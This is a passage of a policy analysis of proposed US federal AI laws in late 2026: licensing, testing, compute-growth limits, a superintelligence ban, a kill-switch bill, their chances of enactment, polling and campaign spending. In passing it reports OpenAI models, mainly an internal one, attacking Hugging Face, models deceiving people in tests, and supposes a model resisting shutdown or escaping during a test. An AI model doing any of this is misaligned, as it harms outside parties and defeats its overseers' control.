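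The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft is instead based on a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account that the negotiators had not yet agreed how much power to give the government or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the talks more narrowly, as about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

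Another bill, the American AI Security Act, dates from 18 September. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) says the bill would impose mandatory requirements, unlike the voluntary framework in Trump's June order.

### The SAFE AI Act and limits on growth

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. The act is the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with sponsors from both parties.

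The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A regulator would back these evaluators, which Karpf found was missing from the voluntary version at Anthropic.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. If the bill had been law in July 2026, Hugging Face could probably have sued OpenAI under this provision.

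The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues, who quote the draft, call the Act the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement, and they think CAISI could use it to ban fully automated AI research.

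Compute is the most obvious input to limit, so the draft could lead to a training cap without Congress voting on a specific limit. If a company's largest run could grow only threefold a year, instead of the recent fivefold, then after two years it could train with 9 times its present compute rather than 25 times.

The effect on capabilities would be smaller, because better algorithms would keep making each operation more useful. If Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold algorithmic gain each year is right, effective compute would still grow 30-fold a year under the limit, compared with 50-fold without it. AI systems that do research could speed up these gains, which is a reason to limit automated research as well as compute.

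Under the draft's wording, the company sets the bounds and CAISI enforces them. If CAISI could not reject a bound as too loose, a company could promise to grow no faster than it already planned to. The power to require human oversight seems less vulnerable to this problem, because the required level would not depend on the company's forecast.

### A ban with permits below it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also promoting it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and create a licensing system to replace the pause.

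*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind.

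The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. After that, a developer would submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before offering a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These two steps would resemble licences for training and release.

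Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the permit system would require developers to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary would define "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as the technology changed. This would avoid a fixed compute threshold, which better algorithms make obsolete, but it would leave the most important term in the law to one official.

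The penalties are far harsher than in the other bills. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, and companies could be forced to close (a "corporate death penalty").

The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. The government would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence and could use export controls to stop others abroad from building it. These provisions resemble ControlAI's demands for licences, inspections and a ban, though ControlAI would set a fixed licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

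### Amodei's November outline

Dario Amodei's November essay outlines legislation, but no member of Congress had adopted it as a bill by early December. The SAFE AI Act has a counterpart to each of the essay's five elements, including the speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts cover testing, but neither has comparable speed limits, according to Hashim and colleagues.

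Amodei's proposal is much narrower than the Sanders and Casar pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. A rule against what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement would still let AI systems help build their successors, as they already do, as long as people kept some part in the process.

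A regulator could impose a speed limit by requiring staff to approve each experiment, restricting the compute available to AI research agents, or setting a minimum time between model generations. Staff approval would most easily become a formality, since a person who has to check hundreds of experiments a day will not examine any of them closely. Inspectors could check a compute limit more easily, but they would have to tell automated research apart from other work on the same chips. A minimum interval would require a definition of a new generation, which is hard to write because companies now improve one base model for months through reinforcement learning.

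Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps towards the five elements and hopes to formalise them. If it follows its own speed limits for a while, a regulator would learn which of these forms can work and whether the company keeps to the limits when a competitor is ahead.

### A model that never leaves the company

The example of a model used only by its developer shows how much the bills differ. Suppose all of them became law on 1 March 2027 in the form described here. A company has $12 billion in revenue and has spent well over $10 billion on AI in the last three years. It starts a training run of 10^27 FLOP on 1 June and finishes it on 1 September. The company never offers the model to anyone outside and uses it only to design and run experiments for its successor.

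The Ban Superintelligence Act would apply to this model first. If the model counted as advanced, the bill's pause would forbid the run in June unless the new department had opened and written its rules within three months. Under those rules, the company would have to submit a plan before development, and the department would monitor the model at every stage. The bill's requirement for approval before public deployment would never apply.

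Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order almost as soon as the bill became law. But Jacobs describes this power as one for a "serious and immediate danger", and a model quietly running experiments may not look like one. Most other duties would begin after 18 months, on 1 September 2028. By then the model would have been doing research for a year, and the first model evaluators see might be its successor or the one after that.

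The July version of the FRONTIER Act would place the company in the top tier and require it to hire a verifier and report catastrophic risks from its internal use of the model. If the revised bill keeps these requirements, the government would know about the model, but it could halt the research only if its power to block models extended to internal use.

Neither the MONITOR Act's release licence nor the Senate draft's power to block a release would apply, because the company releases nothing. The Senate draft's duty of care might apply if a court decided that an internal research tool was a product, which seems doubtful. The Hawley–Blumenthal prohibition on deployment would apply only if internal use counts as deployment "in interstate or foreign commerce".

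Two smaller bills address the problem more directly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The government could also order a shutdown or restrictions (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. An internal model was mainly responsible for that attack, so limiting the bill to released products would make little sense.

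The other is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop new models on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office describes it as a direct response to the July statement by AI company employees. CAISI would learn about the hypothetical company's project but could not slow it. The three Commerce Department bills would leave in place California's reports on internal use under SB 53, but the Senate draft could end them by overriding state AI laws.

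Amodei's speed limits are aimed at this use of a model. Whether they would stop it depends on how much of the research people still do.

### Definitions, capacity, delay and discretion

Critics of a ban can object first that its definitions are too broad. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, while the term usually means AI far more capable than people. A prosecutor might argue that some models of late 2026 already meet the summary's definition. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Current models can deceive people in tests, so a literal reading could cover products already on sale.

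Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems and says he is enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. That clarifies the intention, but engineers who could face 20 years in prison would want the limit written into the bill's definitions. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

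Some people in the technology industry object to any mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good reply to those who prefer self-regulation, but it does not address what happens if China does not pause. To address that, the bill directs the new department to seek international agreements, though the American pause would begin without waiting for them.

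The SAFE AI Act uses a vaguer term, the rate of growth in capabilities. There is no agreed scale for it, and a company's progress might look slow on a benchmark its models had nearly mastered and fast on a new one. Jacobs presents flexibility as an advantage, because the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The sponsors are asking experts to comment on the draft, so they could still choose a measure or leave that choice to CAISI.

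Agency capacity is a problem for every bill that requires tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an AI company's June proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release. Under that plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. If a licence had no deadline, an understaffed agency would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

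The June draft offered CAISI $100 million a year, which equals about 22 hours of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. The SAFE AI Act would need more staff than the other Commerce Department bills because government employees would do the testing themselves. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would pass much of the work to private verifiers, but someone would first have to set up and license those organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. None of the three sponsors addresses staffing in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

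Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but object most to its delay. If training compute continues to grow fivefold a year, the largest runs will be about 11 times bigger after 18 months. The emergency power covers part of the gap. Beyer says Congress must act swiftly and also get the law right, but CAISI would need some of the delay to hire evaluators and write standards, so shortening it might just produce weaker tests.

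Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, by contrast, delay would hurt developers, because they would have to wait for the government. The consumer finance agency created by the Dodd-Frank Act took a year to open, and a new cabinet department would also have to write rules for a technology its staff were still learning to test. Supporters of a pause may welcome a slow start, but the department's opponents in Congress could easily prolong the pause or discredit the law by withholding money.

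The objection to official discretion is the hardest to settle, because the government needs some discretion to deal with unforeseen dangers. The June export controls showed how the executive branch may use a broad power. It acted within days, through private letters, and treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. The bills would give officials clearer authority, but phrases such as "unacceptably dangerous" still leave room for favouritism.

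Jacobs answers that the emergency power is "targeted", and the sponsors promise due process and strong oversight. The Senate negotiators would let a company challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. Anthropic's draft limited officials the most, through its billion-dollar and 50-casualty thresholds, and safety advocates attacked it for this. A government that must show that a disaster is imminent would rarely stop a harmless model, but it might have to wait until a dangerous one was almost out of control.

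## How likely licensing limits and bans are

Some bills before Congress have a fair chance of becoming law, but the strictest have the least support. In 2027, Congress could pass a requirement to test frontier models if President Trump agreed to sign it. A legal limit on training would probably take a different president, an agreement with China or a serious incident.

### The votes in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. When the new Congress meets in January, their Senate caucus will have 56 of the 100 senators, including two independents. By 5 December, they had won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, up from at least 258 on 22 November (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026).

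Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because 41 senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, describes two ways round it. Bills on spending and taxes can pass with 51 votes, and a simple majority could change the 60-vote rule itself. Schumer, whom Democrats kept as their Senate leader on 1 December, has refused to say whether he would support changing the rule. A budget bill might pay for more staff at CAISI, but a licence requirement would probably break the strict limits on what those bills can contain.

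If Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him. The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

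An override would therefore require a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans to vote against their own president. This makes Trump a bigger obstacle than the filibuster. A bill's sponsors could probably find the four Republican senators needed to end a filibuster if he backed it, but abolishing the filibuster wouldn't help a bill he opposed, because he could still veto it. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) makes the same point about Democratic plans in general, which his veto could block until 2029.

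Few Republicans had put their names to any of the stronger bills by early December.

| Bill | Republicans publicly involved |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Celeste Maloy, a House member |
| MONITOR Act | None |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | None formally, though Jay Obernolte was still in talks |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | None among its announced sponsors |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Senator Josh Hawley |
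| AI Kill Switch Act | Nathaniel Moran, a House member |
| Senate draft | Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, as negotiators in September |

Thune and Cruz could deliver more votes than anyone else in the table, but they wanted to override state laws and will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. According to Hashim and colleagues, Moran has since argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. A Republican could use that argument to defend required testing much more easily than a training cap.

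### What a president could do alone

A president's officials can hold back a finished model without a new law, by a legally doubtful order or just by asking, as happened with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. The government could also demand reports under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, or refuse to buy from companies that skip its tests.

Stopping a training run inside the United States would be much harder to justify. The president's emergency economic powers mainly concern dealings with foreigners. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A company whose training run the government had halted would cite that case. A president might have more success with indirect pressure, such as requiring companies to get export licences for the foreign researchers who handle a model's weights.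 The next president could cancel any of these measures on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order.

### What the polls measure

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Earlier that month, Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The difference between the polls could come from the wording of the questions, from polling voters instead of all adults, or from news between the two.

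Regulation in general also has broad support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. The centre surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

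Poll answers depend considerably on the question. When AP-NORC asked people to rate several government priorities one at a time, about half called promoting innovation extremely or very important. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, made respondents choose by asking, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76 percent and innovation 12 percent. Many people evidently value innovation but would put safety first if they had to choose, so a politician could truthfully quote a poll in support of either.

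Poll results also depend on whether respondents are offered a "not sure" option. In AP-NORC's poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In *Trump and AI*, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent were not sure. Only 2 percent were unsure about his performance as president, so a large group seems to have no settled view of his AI policy.

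Other polls bear more directly on limits. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, a poll that the news site Transformer published in December found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But a slowdown could mean anything from a few more weeks of testing to a moratorium, and a voter who wants one may still object to the officials who would run it. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than favored either party.

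### Whether AI decides votes

People can be very worried about AI without voting on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but just 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In November's NBC exit poll, by contrast, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). Public concern grew between the two polls, but they also measured different things. A voter can call many issues major factors but can name only two as the most important. The exit poll also included data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity bills or noise.

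Commentators disagree about how much AI influenced the election. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided only some local races and ballot measures. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Hashim's view fits the evidence better, since Democrats gained seats almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, separates AI's role in the campaign from the result's effect on policy. This distinction is useful, since legislators elected because of food prices can still vote for an AI bill.

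They may also act on what they expect from the next election. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls AI the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential race. His job gives him an interest in shaping what candidates say about it.

### Campaign money and economic interests

Gage reports that AI-focused political groups had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups that favour light regulation, and $44.4 million came from groups that favour stronger safeguards or want to punish politicians who take AI industry money.

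The AI industry gave money to both sides. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main network opposed to strict rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave it another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit arm of Public First, the main safety network. Describing the lobbying as a contest between the industry and the public is therefore misleading, though Anthropic's donation gives critics another reason to suspect regulatory capture.

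Leading the Future picked three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in Congress. The Republicans it backed mostly lost. Two other groups attack candidates they link to the AI industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Gage warns against reading much into those losses, because most of the targets were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Members of Congress may still conclude that they have less to fear from the industry's money, which would give them one less reason to oppose a bill, whether or not the money ever decided a race.

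The economic stakes are far larger than the campaign spending. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms. Shareholders, pension savers, chip makers and builders of data centres stand to lose if AI companies buy less computing power. A testing rule would cost them little, but a training cap would hurt them directly because larger training runs are one of the main reasons to buy new chips.

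Restrictions on data centres may become the first effective limit on compute. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, in ten states. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Such bans would make large training runs rarer and more expensive, even if no official had judged a model dangerous. They would also delay ordinary uses of AI, and companies could respond by building in other states or abroad.

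### The case for an early law and the case against it

On 4 November Hashim forecast that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. It would include tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim gave no probability and said that nothing is certain with Trump.

In this argument, Democrats need four Republican votes in the Senate. More Republicans may be willing to defy Trump after such a heavy defeat, and the industry's campaign groups look less threatening. AI companies have reason to soften their opposition, because they may face a Democratic president from 2029. Trump himself may blame his advisers for the defeat and sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier.

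Several later events support Hashim. Two strong bills appeared in early December, and the White House set deadlines for outside auditors. That week Brockman, who had helped fund Leading the Future, joined Sam Altman in calling for standards to keep people in control. A release licence would also largely write into law what the administration did in June.

The first reason to doubt that licensing limits or bans will pass is that Trump has opposed slowing AI down, because he thinks China would gain an advantage. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that neither he nor Congress was likely to act on the larger dangers. The only measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The election changed the votes in Congress, but bills still go to Trump for his signature.

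Democrats could also use their majority to address other AI issues. About 8 in 10 adults in AP-NORC's poll wanted the government to protect workers, as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Congress could respond to voters' worries about jobs, children and electricity bills, and claim to have acted on AI without regulating frontier models. Some Democrats may prefer to save the issue for the 2028 election, though Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, argues that the party can't wait that long.

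These two arguments are mostly about different policies. Hashim predicts testing and approval, which would leave a company free to train any model. Trump's objection to slowing down is a strong reason to doubt a training cap but a weaker reason to doubt a testing law, since his own June order and September accord rely on tests and audits. The disagreement is over whether he would make those tests and audits compulsory, since he has so far kept them voluntary. Hashim's forecast would look much stronger if several Republican senators sponsored a bill in early 2027, or if the White House named the concessions it wanted in return for a signature.

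### The options in the United States

The next table gives a judgement of each option's chance of becoming federal law before Trump's term ends in January 2029, assuming no AI incident much worse than the Hugging Face breach.

| Option | Chance of enactment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required testing | Somewhat better than even | Both parties and the largest companies accept some form of it |
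| Release licence | Somewhat below even | The government has acted this way already, but Trump would have to sign a formal power |
| Training licence | Unlikely | The main bill that requires one has no known Republican support |
| Training cap | Very unlikely as a fixed limit | It would cost the companies most, and Trump opposes slowing down |
| Ban on advanced training | Very unlikely | It combines the objections to a cap with severe criminal penalties |

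Required testing is the most likely option, partly because even a weak law would count. For example, a law could have a private firm test a model and file a report, without letting anyone act on the result. Congress is more likely to pass a law like that than one that requires models to reach a minimum score.

The SAFE AI Act's growth limits are more plausible than a fixed cap because Congress would not have to choose a number. But legislators often remove such provisions when they need the other party's votes or, as in California and New York, the governor's signature.

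The chance of a ban passing depends heavily on what it would forbid. Congress might agree to forbid a "superintelligence" far beyond any existing system, because that would affect nobody at first. The Sanders and Casar bill is harder to pass because it would also pause work on models that companies are building now.

Any forecast also has to specify whether it means when a law is signed or when its duties begin. If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act in April 2027, most of its duties would begin in October 2028, a month before the presidential election. The next president would take office in January 2029 and choose the officials who enforce the act.

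### The EU, Britain and China

The EU already requires testing above its compute threshold, and the Commission can withdraw a dangerous model. A release licence would require amending the AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and which the EU was mostly loosening in 2026. The ban that followed the Grok scandal shows the EU can act within months if a suitable bill is already under way. Still, a general release licence is unlikely by 2029, and a training licence or cap is very unlikely. Most of the largest developers train elsewhere, so the EU has more influence over what they may sell in Europe than over what they train. Smith suggests the new Congress could bring closer ties with Europe, which might make it easier to agree on common testing standards.

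A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass a law without opposition votes, so new limits depend mainly on whether the government wants them. Public pressure is growing. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings about AI in September. The most likely step is to make Britain's voluntary tests compulsory, since it already has the expert staff to do so. A training limit is much less likely, because it would affect few developers besides Google DeepMind and could drive their work abroad.

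China has something close to a release licence for public chatbots, and its government could extend that review to training by administrative order. The Chinese leadership therefore faces fewer legal obstacles than any American president. But it has less reason to restrict training while its companies are behind and short of advanced chips. A Chinese training licence is plausible as a way to keep the government informed and in control, but a cap is unlikely unless the United States accepts one too.

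### How another incident would change the odds

An incident would raise the chance of some new AI rule more than the chance of a limit on training. Much would depend on what caused the incident. The table is conjecture, based on how governments responded to earlier shocks.

| Incident | Response it would favour |
|---|---|
| Criminals use a released American model to shut down hospitals | A release licence and liability for the developer |
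| An unreleased model escapes during a test and does lasting damage | Testing before internal use, and perhaps a training licence |
| A foreign state steals the weights of a frontier model | Secrecy, background checks and tighter security |
| China uses AI in a damaging attack on the United States | Faster American development and stricter chip controls |
| A long blackout has a cause that experts dispute | Investigations and stricter duties to report |

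Only an escape by an unreleased model would point clearly to training as the problem. Even then, a company could blame poor isolation, which OpenAI largely assumed was at fault when it responded to the Hugging Face breach. Campaigners for a cap would have to show that a smaller model could not have done the same damage.

A larger disaster would make drastic action more likely, but that action might not reduce training. A few deaths might be enough to win four Republican senators' votes for a testing law. Mass casualties could persuade a president to claim emergency powers and Congress to approve them afterwards. By then, the government might want to take control of the technology instead of limiting it.

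Congress set a precedent for government control in 1946, when it gave the government ownership of nuclear materials and the plants that made them, and kept much of the science secret. This shut private companies out, while the government went on to build thousands of bombs. Nationalising the frontier AI companies could likewise end private training runs and lead to a larger public one. The steel mills ruling would make this difficult without Congress. It would also be very expensive, because the government would owe the owners compensation. A contract that placed the leading laboratories under military direction might achieve much the same for less money.

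Secrecy is easier to impose, as the classified tests in Trump's June order show. After an incident, officials might restrict who could learn what a model can do, and companies might keep more models for internal use. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether training had slowed, and a licence requirement for releasing models would cover fewer of the most capable ones.

Governments can also respond by protecting whatever the AI threatens. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. This left the companies free to go on training. That same week, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about chips diverted to China. Huang said he had not known. The legislators want to keep America ahead, but their anger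 over smuggling could lead to a system for tracking chips, which a training cap would need.

The timing of an incident could matter as much as its size. If it happened in the first half of 2027, Democratic committee chairs would have several drafts ready and more than a year before the next campaign peaked. If it happened in the autumn of 2028, each party might prefer to blame the other, although the candidates might also compete to promise strict rules. If it happened in early 2029, a new president could sign legislation that Trump had refused to sign.

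The odds would rise most if Congress gave officials the power to halt development before an incident occurred, because officials with existing powers have acted much faster than legislatures. If the SAFE AI Act passed between January 2027 and January 2028, an incident that would have led only to hearings at the start of that period might lead to a halted training run at the end of it, provided the Commerce Secretary was willing to use the Act's emergency power.
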